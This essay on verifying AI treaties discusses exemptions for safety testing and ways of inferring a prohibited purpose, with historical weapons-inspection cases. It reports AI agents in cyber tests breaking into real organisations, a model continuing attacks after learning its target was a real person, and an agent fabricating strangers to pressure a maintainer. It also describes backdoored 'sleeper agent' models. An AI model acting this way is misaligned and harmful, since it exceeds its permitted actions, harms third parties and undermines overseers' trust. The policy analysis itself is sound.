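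Some researchers train a model to misbehave so they can study whether anyone would notice and whether ordinary safety training would fix it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Developers could hardly have learned this without building such a model.

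The experiment leaves behind a set of weights that behaves normally until the right cue appears. An employee or a thief could secretly put it into a real product. An inspector who found the file could not tell from the weights whether it was an experiment or a sabotaged product awaiting delivery. The published method is also useful to a saboteur, though a capable one could probably have worked it out without the paper.

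Rosenberg and several non-governmental organisations proposed that biodefence programmes stop creating new germs for threat assessment, because there are too many possible germs to guess which ones to prepare for. The argument is weaker for AI, because an experiment on one artificial fault can show that a whole method of safety training is unreliable, which is useful even if no attacker ever plants that fault. The argument still has some force against building increasingly capable misbehaving models just to see what they can do.

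### When cyber tests reached real organisations

Cyber-attack testing produced the clearest evidence in 2026 that a test and an attack can look the same to an outsider. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, gaining access to some internal data and credentials. After analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, the company still did not know which model was responsible, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

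Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the breach during an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible, and that its actions went against the goals of the task. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A victim in a rival country might have been less willing to accept OpenAI's explanation.

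The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when Reuters published *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

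That review missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, which occurred during a test in January. Neither outsiders nor Anthropic identified it as an intrusion until August, when the company found it while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

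Governments run such tests too. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, covers 122 runs of one cyber test in July 2026, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour.

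The volunteer maintainer of one of the targeted software projects saw strangers urging him to accept harmful code, and he refused. He had no way to know that an AI model had invented the strangers, or that the model was operating from a British government computer. If he had traced the traffic, he would naturally have concluded that Britain was attacking the project.

These tests looked like attacks because testers set out to reproduce what a skilled attacker could do, with the safeguards off. Once the agents reached real systems, their actions were the same as an attacker's. The evidence of a peaceful purpose was in instructions, contracts and staff messages held inside the organisations running the tests. The safeguards on commercial AI models also couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the intrusion with those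 models.

The operator's purpose also doesn't fully predict what an agent will do. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, summarises follow-up studies by AISI and Anthropic. AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic restarted the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The agent's conduct was hostile even though the testers' purpose was protective, so a ban based only on their purpose, as under the general purpose criterion, could miss the danger.

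After a cyber test, the testers still have transcripts of successful attacks and a model without its usual filters, both of which an insider could copy. They may also hold victims' passwords or data. Some material is left in public, where anyone might find it. One of AISI's agents left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, and AISI had to work with the website to clean up.

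The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, contains an exemption for testing that may be too wide. The bill would require developers to report certain disasters and losses of control, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A regulator might argue that a test stops being structured once it reaches a third party's computers, but a developer's lawyers could argue the opposite. If the lawyers prevailed, the exemption would cover the incident that the bill's sponsors cited as an example.

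### Safety research that makes models better

Some safety research also makes models more capable, so "safety" could become a label for ordinary development. One example is training models on human ratings of their answers, a method for making them behave as people want. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method became standard in commercial chatbots.

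In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues studied the overlap more broadly by giving each of many language models a single score for general capability and checking how closely its safety test results followed that score. Results on several popular tests, including ones on ethics and truthfulness, followed it closely, so a developer could report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. Results on tests of social bias followed it much less. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were rated less safe because they knew more.

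These are correlations across models, so they don't show that safety research caused the gains in capability. They may show only that some safety tests measure the wrong thing. Other safety work, such as the data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, doesn't change a model's general abilities. The link between safety and capability therefore depends on the method, and an exemption for all "safety research" would be too generous.

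The artefact here is usually a published technique, which any developer can use, including one working on a banned system. Even a report on risk can help competitors. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted much of it, partly for commercial reasons. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details also risked showing others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

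### A bounded exemption for AI

The chemical rules suggest what a narrower exemption could contain. The numbers in this draft are invented, like those in the draft clause on mass harm that it would accompany:

1. A developer declares exempt work to an inspectorate seven days before it starts, naming the model, the ability under study and the site. In an emergency it may start at once and declare within 24 hours.
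2. A project may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP of additional training and run up to 500 copies of the model at once. Projects that use less than 10²¹ FLOP on a published model need no declaration.
3. Each country names up to five sites and keeps all declared work there. If a test reaches anyone else's systems, the exemption no longer covers it, and the developer must report it within 24 hours of finding out.
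4. Outside observers may read transcripts and interview staff at any time, but do not approve individual tests.
5. When a project ends, the developer deletes all copies of the dangerous model except one, which it seals at the site. It keeps the transcripts for five years.

These rules could slow defence, as the Pentagon said the biological protocol would. The CWC's 180 days' notice certainly would; by comparison, the whole dispute over American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Seven days' notice is a modest delay for a planned evaluation, but a company under attack can't wait that long, so the draft has an emergency route. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the intrusion into its systems in hours, using a published model on its own computers, and nobody could have declared that work a week ahead.

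The compute cap would rarely restrict testers. It is about three times the compute an attacker could buy with the $1 million budget OpenAI assumes, and a hundredth of what the commercial chatbot in the hypothetical data centre needs. A developer therefore couldn't train a new leading model and call it safety research. But the cyber-attack model took exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would not distinguish a tester's version from an attacker's.

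The limit on copies burdens developers more. Suppose a developer needs 141,006 test runs, the number in Anthropic's first review, and each run occupies one copy for two hours. The work would take about 24 days with 500 copies and 235 days with 50, a delay the developer could reasonably object to. Yet 500 copies are plenty for an attacker, who may need only one. The limit mainly restricts how much damage a test can do if it goes wrong, and it does this imprecisely because one running copy can serve several agents.

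Small laboratories would suffer most from declarations and named sites. Much academic work on misbehaving models uses published models and little compute, so the draft exempts it. This exemption creates a gap that the CWC's drafters refused to allow for protective work. At the chip prices used earlier, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $3,300, so the army that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model for $1,400 could do the same work without declaring anything, as could the makers of ChatBIT.

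Naming test sites would otherwise be a small burden for large developers, which already run cyber tests on separate equipment. An inspectorate that knew the sites could also quickly tell a victim whether any declared test was under way. Hugging Face could have asked on the first day. The answer would help less if the agent had hidden where its traffic came from, as happened in the British case, or if the developer didn't yet know that its test had escaped. Anthropic didn't discover the January intrusion until August, so it could have reported it within 24 hours of discovery but not within 24 hours of the event.

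Observers take up staff time and see secrets, but they don't have to delay a test if they can't veto it. Anthropic has started trying this. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can now see the company's internal systems much as its employees do. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four intrusions, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

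The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change, but a rival government would still not rely on a review that the inspected company could suppress. The number of reviewers is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that METR's six embedded researchers cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A treaty would need more observers, and they would have to report in confidence to the inspectorate.

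Researchers would have most reason to resist the deletion rule. Anthropic learned how unusual Mythos 5's behaviour was by running the same model again months later, which it could not have done if it had destroyed the weights. Keeping a sealed copy would allow such reruns. Inspectors couldn't confirm that all other copies had been deleted, so this rule would depend more on trust than its chemical equivalent does.

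Transcripts may contain working attacks, but destroying them would be a mistake. They were the only reason anyone found the January intrusion, and a rule requiring their destruction would help a developer hide a prohibited attack. The draft therefore requires that transcripts be kept in custody, which makes each of the five sites an obvious target for thieves and more expensive to guard.

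## Inferring a prohibited purpose from indirect evidence

Few governments would declare a forbidden project, and a government that wanted to hide one could describe the work as testing or defence. Inspectors who doubt such a description have to rely on indicators, which are observable facts that make a prohibited purpose more or less likely without proving it. An indicator is useful only if it appears more often at violators' sites than at lawful ones, so a locked door tells an inspector nothing if every company locks its doors.

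### Scoring laboratories in biology

Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, propose a scoring system for biological laboratories. They would keep the BWC's ban by purpose but spare inspectors from having to prove what a laboratory intends. The paper was the runner-up in a 2025 competition, according to NTI's *Introducing the Winners of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition* (2025), and it remains a proposal. Its name stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency:

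- Technical risk covers dangerous agents that a laboratory has no good reason to hold, and containment too weak for them.
- Executive oversight covers leadership, training and whether the laboratory has a biosafety committee.
- Negligence covers missing records, safety plans, staff vetting and reviews of research that others could misuse.
- Transparency covers refusal of audits or peer review, hidden protocols and vague research aims.

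Assessors rate the laboratory from Tier 1 to Tier 4 on each indicator and can then average the ratings. A Tier 1 laboratory is open, well supervised and careful. A Tier 2 laboratory is probably peaceful but has uneven safety practices. A Tier 3 laboratory clearly breaks safety rules, conceals work or can't explain it. In Tier 4, strong circumstantial evidence suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence. Bijl and colleagues think such evidence could justify a formal investigation.

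Averaging can hide one grave sign, as three invented laboratories show:

| Laboratory | Technical risk | Executive oversight | Negligence | Transparency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence institute with an unexplained stock of anthrax | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Vaccine company that guards its methods | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Poor hospital laboratory that stores patients' samples | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |

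The defence institute and the vaccine company have the same average, which rounds to Tier 2. The hospital is in Tier 3, although it has no hostile purpose.

Assessors could go by the worst score instead. That would put the institute in Tier 4, but it would put the hospital there too. It would also produce more false alarms. If each of the four indicators wrongly flagged 10% of lawful laboratories, and the errors were unrelated, 34% would have at least one flag. A narrower rule might work better. An unexplained stock of a dangerous agent would trigger an investigation by itself, but a missing safety plan would not.

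The hospital does badly because the framework assumes that intent "can be implied by the absence of critical biosafety and biosecurity measures". But a competent weapons programme has reasons to contain its germs, vet its staff and keep careful records, and a poor laboratory may lack the money to do so. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that many poorer countries have limited resources, and want the scheme to include help for them. They also concede that combining safety and security can blur the line between an accident and a violation. Missing safeguards are good enough evidence of danger to justify a visit or assistance, but they are weak evidence of a hostile purpose.

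Bijl and colleagues hope that grades will cause less diplomatic friction than a verdict of guilty or innocent, because a poor grade does not directly accuse a country of making weapons. That may be true of Tier 3, but a government with a Tier 4 laboratory would probably treat the grade as an accusation, since the tier's definition mentions deliberate misuse.

### How nuclear inspectors assess a whole country

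The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has looked at each country as a whole since the early 1990s, as well as checking individual plants. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the method. The great majority of the information comes from a country's own reports and the agency's inspections, and the rest from satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. In a typical year the agency received about 700,000 entries in countries' nuclear accounts, but only about 150 reports of suppliers turning down nuclear-related purchase enquiries.

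A group of specialists for each country checks whether all this is consistent. They may compare a country's declared depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding. If particles on a swab don't match the declared work, analysts look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, and then raise the matter with the government. The agency also checks outside tips and has found some not credible.

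The method deliberately separates capability from intention. Analysts work out the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, given its plants and skills, without judging whether its government wants to. They may adjust inspections for six factors:

- the type of inspection agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the country;
- the country's nuclear plants and technical abilities;
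- the quality of its national accounting system;
- which inspection methods are practicable there;
- how well the country and the agency cooperate;
- the agency's past experience in the country.

The list is closed and excludes political considerations. Even so, discussions among members became tense after disagreements surfaced in 2012, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021). The IAEA wrote its 2014 document to answer members' questions, and its repeated promises of objectivity and equal treatment suggest that some members feared biased or unequal treatment.

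The agency must address every anomaly before it reaches a favourable conclusion, so good records at ten plants can't make up for an unexplained particle at an eleventh. Even then, it concludes only that inspectors found no indication of a violation. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material in 75 countries had stayed in peaceful use. It was still evaluating another 63 countries that had accepted the necessary inspections. These pending evaluations are not treated as evidence that those countries are building nuclear weapons.

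An AI inspectorate could copy the closed list, the search for innocent errors and the category for unresolved questions. It would have more trouble copying the nuclear material accounts, which remain the core of the nuclear system. Inspectors can confirm an entry in those accounts by weighing and testing the uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is a record the operator writes of each chip's activity.

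### Six indicators for AI

Computing that an operator can't account for would be the most useful warning sign. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator of a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The invented data centre with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If the operator can account for 95% of them, the other 5% is still enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be enough to make the cyber-attack model twelve times, though it is only an eighth of what the commercial chatbot needs.

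The gap may well be innocent. Chips break down, training runs crash, and customers who rent chips may not tell the operator what they are doing. A violator with a very large project would struggle to avoid a gap, but the gap left by a small project would be within the normal range. The violator could also register the prohibited run as something else. For this reason, the forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only overall figures, such as a model's total training compute, would not be enough.

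Unexplained secrecy is much weaker evidence, because AI companies now keep most of their methods from competitors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the Noahpinion blog, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed results on how performance grows with compute and data in 2022. It urges companies to return to that openness. If they did, a laboratory that published nothing would stand out. For now, a violator only has to be as secretive as an ordinary company, and can publish some harmless research if questioned.

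Military control of a project is better evidence of a prohibited purpose than military funding, which would flag every company with a defence contract, including OpenAI and Google. An inspector might ask whether a defence ministry appoints the project's leaders, pays its researchers or decides what they train. But military control can also be innocent, because armed forces run hospitals, supply depots and research that no treaty forbids. Many lawful sites would show signs of military control in a country where the state and private companies are as closely connected as Kot describes in China.

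A ministry can hide its money behind a front company or a university grant more easily than it can hide its people, because specialists are few and their colleagues notice when they leave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies use financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them. Only two of the eight verification proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares include monitoring researchers' employment, while five include protection for whistleblowers.

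Specialised training data can be more direct evidence of purpose, but defenders often need the same data. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how companies that make DNA to order could screen orders with a model trained on the genetic signatures of dangerous organisms. A weapons designer would want to train on much the same material. Data about a particular target, such as the control systems of a neighbour's power grid, would be harder to explain, though a firm that services the grid might hold it too. Inspectors may never see such data, because companies guard their training data closely for commercial reasons and a violator can easily hide a small data set or do without one.

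Missing safety governance is the AI version of the sign that Bijl and colleagues rely on. Inspectors might find that a developer never tests for dangerous abilities, or keeps no record of who can copy its model weights. A small start-up or university group may lack both the staff and the money for such controls. A state programme has both, and would want strict control of its weights anyway to keep spies out. A serious violator could easily avoid showing this sign, so it would mostly identify careless or underfunded developers.

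Refusal of access can also have several causes, though it looks more suspicious. The IAEA could not confirm for 2025 that all of Ukraine's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, and it also could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. The European Union attributes the failure in Ukraine to conditions outside Ukraine's control and the failure in Iran to Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. An AI company might also refuse access because a visitor to its data centre could see its model weights or its customers' work.

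Protecting trade secrets would be a less convincing excuse for refusing an inspection if inspectors could offer a check that revealed very little. A company has less to protect when it refuses to let a sealed device confirm the length of a training run than when it refuses to show its code, so refusing the device is better evidence of a prohibited purpose. However, a violator who can delete the relevant files in minutes doesn't need to refuse inspection.

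### What one flag is worth

Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites and 2% of them, or 4, are violators. An indicator appears at 80% of violators and 10% of lawful sites. On average, it flags 3.2 violators and 19.6 of the 196 lawful sites, or about 3 and 20. The probability that a flagged site is a violator is therefore:

3.2 / (3.2 + 19.6) = 14%

The indicator is eight times as common among violators as among lawful sites, but lawful sites outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so about six out of seven flagged sites are lawful.

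A second indicator of equal strength helps a good deal if it is independent. Independence here means that among lawful sites, those with the first sign are no more likely than the others to have the second, and that the same is true among violators. The two signs then appear together at 2.56 violators and 1.96 lawful sites:

2.56 / (2.56 + 1.96) = 57%

If the second sign appears at the same sites as the first, it adds no information, so the probability stays at 14%. Most real pairs of signs would fall somewhere between. If half the lawful sites with the first sign also had the second, about 10 lawful sites would show both, and the probability would be only 21%.

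Several of the AI indicators are not independent, because commercial secrecy can explain them all. A company that wants to protect its methods will publish little, hide its training data and keep visitors out. An inspector who treated these as three separate warnings would be counting one ordinary motive three times. Similarly, two intelligence agencies that study the same satellite photograph provide only one indicator. A gap in the compute register and a payment from a defence ministry are more likely to be independent, because they appear in different records and have different innocent causes.

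A whistleblower can provide direct knowledge of what a project is for, which none of the six indicators does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that some people inside a secret project would worry about its dangers. But informants can be mistaken, hold a grudge or work for a rival, so inspectors would still need to check their accounts against other evidence.

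The percentages in this example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. There appear to be no measurements of how often any of the six signs occurs at lawful AI sites. If 10% of sites were violators, one flag would mean a 47% chance of a violation. If instead violators learned to hide the sign, so that only 20% of them showed it, one flag would mean a 4% chance. General secrecy might be an even weaker sign. If every violator and 90% of lawful sites were secretive, finding that a site was secretive would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to 2.2%.

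### Choosing where to inspect

A 14% chance of a violation is far too low to justify sanctions, but it is a good reason to visit one site before another. States have long disagreed about how many visits to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

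If the AI inspectorate in the example above made seven visits a year to randomly chosen sites, it would reach about one violator every seven years. If it chose at random among the 23 flagged sites instead, it would reach about one a year. Even three visits a year to flagged sites would reach more violators than seven visits to randomly chosen sites. Only four or five sites would have two independent flags, so seven visits could cover them all.

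*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes using satellite images and public information, such as news reports and social media posts, to identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that under past treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as governments that inspected each other directly. For AI, it recommends relying mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with on-site inspections as a backup.

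Inspectors should keep some random visits, though. One violator in five does not show the first flag, and more than a third would escape a rule requiring two flags. If inspectors visited only flagged sites, violators would also have a strong incentive to learn which signs to avoid.

A needless inspection takes a few days and exposes some secrets, whereas a wrong finding of guilt could lead to sanctions, the collapse of the agreement or even an attack. Governments have misjudged suspect sites before. Indicators are therefore much better suited to deciding where to inspect than to deciding guilt. Inspectors need to find stronger evidence, such as the training data or the code, before anyone can reasonably conclude that the site is in violation.

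### Who has to explain an anomaly

Inspectors may visit a site and still not know why 5% of its computing is missing. An agreement could then require the state to explain the anomaly, rather than require inspectors to prove a violation. The invented clause on mass harm already partly does this by requiring a party to explain, on request, how a system's type and scale fit its purpose. American export rules apply a comparable presumption when a data centre won't identify its customers.

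The main argument for shifting the burden is that the state has the evidence. In an afternoon, an operator can find an engineer's note about a crashed training run that a foreign inspector might never find. A violator would do best to say nothing if silence carried no penalty.

The IAEA's handling of Iran's nuclear programme is a limited example of the idea in practice. The head of the agency said it could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve outstanding questions. He did not announce that Iran was building a bomb. The agency also considered Iran's conduct in its assessment. Its board asked for a full account of Iran's cooperation, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responds to that request.

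Governments would object on grounds of sovereignty to a duty to answer every question, because they would have to open their companies' records whenever a rival noticed something odd. The rival may mainly want access to the records. Bijl and colleagues expect audits of biological laboratories to raise fears of espionage and lost competitiveness, and AI companies have at least as much to lose. A rival could also fake an anomaly. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that bad actors could feed false information to an AI system that monitors compliance with the BWC, and false information could also be used to force an inspection of a competitor's data centre.

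A state's duty to explain should cover specific, measurable anomalies that it could reasonably account for, such as 8.8 million missing chip-hours. The duty should not extend to proving innocence in general, because no government could show that nobody on its territory has a hidden copy of a prohibited model.

Lawful operators will sometimes fail even that test. Suppose the operator of every flagged site in the earlier example has to explain the activity there. If 90% of the lawful operators succeed and half the violators have a cover story accepted, about 2 lawful sites and 1.6 violators remain unexplained. An unexplained site would then have a 45% chance of being a violator. That is three times the probability after a single flag, but failure to explain still wouldn't be proof. Small laboratories with poor records would probably make up many of the lawful failures.

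A fair procedure would reduce these mistakes. For the BWC, Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes notifying a government of a concern and the reasoning behind it, then giving it a set period to reply in writing before formal consultations begin. If the problem turns out to be a lack of resources, the Review recommends training and funding instead of punishment. An AI agreement would also have to require the site to preserve its logs and power readings from the moment the notice arrives, because evidence is so easy to delete.

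If the reply was unsatisfactory, inspectors could ask for more access. If the state refused, the inspectors could withhold their assurance, as the IAEA does, and other governments would then decide how much risk to accept. This approach protects lawful states from a false verdict, but it lets a determined state leave the question unresolved. In June 2026 the European Union was still calling on Iran to cooperate, and the IAEA could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium.

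## Suspect facilities that were misjudged

Governments that judge a site from indirect evidence sometimes mistake civilian work for weapons work, and sometimes miss real weapons work. Declassified assessments and official inquiries show how this happened at several chemical, biological and nuclear sites. Some of the mistakes are connected. American intelligence missed much of Iraq's weapons work before 1991, and a decade later reported Iraqi weapons work that did not exist.

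### Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The West learned of it from emigrants. American analysts knew of a military biology compound in the city and inferred that it had released anthrax spores into the air. When the US government asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet Union answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

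The story was hard to disprove from abroad. Anthrax occurs in livestock, contaminated meat can kill people, and the BWC had no inspectors. When Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible.

Evidence from inside the city settled the question. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from 42 autopsies, although the KGB had confiscated hospital records. Their results, published in 1993, showed chest damage typical of people who had inhaled spores. Meselson then helped to overturn the explanation he had once found plausible. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, directly downwind of the military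 compound. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Meat sales were unlikely to have produced that pattern. President Yeltsin had already conceded in 1992 that military work caused the outbreak.

Western agencies had suspected the Sverdlovsk compound almost from the start, but they badly underestimated Biopreparat. Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of staff, officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of its Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet government in private, and in January 1991 a team from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites.

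David Kelly, a British member of the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At one site the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming quarantine rules. At another, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said that chambers for testing explosive release were for agricultural projects. The visitors left more convinced that Pasechnik was right, but without an admission.

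Soviet experts toured American sites that December. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he saw no weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report saying there was one. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Teams went to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the process lapsed. By then Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet programme existed. People still dispute whether all of it ended, because outsiders have not inspected the Russian military laboratories.

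### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated plant south-west of Baghdad that the American-led coalition had not bombed. Iraq said it made protein for animal feed. The fermenters could be used either for that or for growing anthrax, but the buildings were oddly far apart and had heavy security. The inspectors suspected the plant for more than three years but could not prove what it was for, and Iraq kept it running.

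Inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission for disarming Iraq, made progress when they looked at what went into the fermenters. They obtained foreign suppliers' records of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, mostly in 1988. Its hospitals, the main lawful users, needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted nearly 200 years. Much of it came in large drums, which suit a factory better than a hospital laboratory. Iraq blamed over-ordering and said that rioters had destroyed some of the stock. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes.

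The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush, recounts that the inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with the imports in early 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents at Al Hakam. In August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons and released a large cache of documents.

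Iraq declared 30,165 litres of agent, 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Before the war, American intelligence had estimated that it might have made up to 1,000 litres. UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction in 1996. Iraq had abandoned the animal-feed story five weeks before Kamil defected, after the growth medium had made it untenable. His defection revealed the weapons, though people sometimes credit him with exposing the programme itself.

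### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

In the summer of 1998 an agent working for the CIA collected soil near Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. A laboratory reported that the soil contained EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. According to the New York Review of Books, the CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount in the sample, and ruled out even an accident. The United States was also looking for targets linked to Osama bin Laden, whose followers had bombed two American embassies in East Africa on 7 August. On 20 August American cruise missiles destroyed the factory, killing one person.

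A week later, *Sudan Plant*, a CBS News report by Mabrey, found US officials still certain of their case. They told her that EMPTA's only known use was in nerve agents. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a fierce critic of the strike, soon relayed a New York Times report that the OPCW disagreed and thought the chemical could have legitimate commercial uses.

The detection of EMPTA in the sample was also puzzling. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that the agent collected the soil two months before the attack and that the laboratory analysed it a month after collection. But a European laboratory that added EMPTA to Sudanese soil recovered less than 2% of the chemical after five days. If it kept breaking down at that rate, less than one ten-billionth of the original amount would remain after a month. Freezing or drying the soil might have slowed the loss, but the US government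 never published how its laboratory stored or tested the sample.

EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, which probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a very similar breakdown product of sarin in a Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack. Al-Shifa's owner, Salah Idris, therefore commissioned tests for both chemicals. The samples came from 13 places, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). None contained EMPTA or EMPA.

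These tests are the best evidence that Al-Shifa did not make EMPTA. Idris had a stake in the result, but European laboratories ran the tests, and a factory that made EMPTA would have struggled to keep its breakdown product out of the drains. The tests do not explain the CIA's sample, which came from outside the factory. As Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out, that sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack. Somebody could have spilled it in transit, or the laboratory that analyzed the CIA's sample could have misidentified a related chemical.

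Sudan asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but the United States opposed the request, and no neutral inspector settled the matter. In May 1999 the United States released Idris's frozen bank accounts instead of defending its evidence in court. A former al-Qaeda member, Jamal al-Fadl, later testified about chemical weapons work at Hilat Koko, a compound a few miles from the factory. The New York Review of Books article raises the possibility that the United States had struck the wrong site.

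### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. Meanwhile, American satellite images showed workers digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists three reasons analysts were worried: the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, nearby dams and a pipeline might supply cooling water, and the same construction crew had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

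Some observers claimed much more than these signs supported. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would help North Korea produce eight to ten nuclear weapons a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*. Others were doubtful. In *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998), Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, attributed the press reports to leaks by American intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy.

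The Clinton administration asked to see the tunnels. North Korea at first said they were for storing food and demanded $300 million for access, but later accepted food aid instead. It also described the site as connected with national security, according to the Arms Control Association. The changing explanations and the demand for money turned out to be poor evidence of a reactor.

The American team spent three days at the site in May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account. Fourteen people measured and filmed all the underground areas, crossing them several times by routes they chose themselves. The areas were almost entirely bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

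The tunnels' emptiness alone would have been weak evidence against a nuclear purpose, because North Korea might not yet have installed a reactor. The measurements were more informative. American experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, but that North Korea could adapt the space with substantial modifications. The State Department (2000) reported that a second team found the space unchanged a year later.

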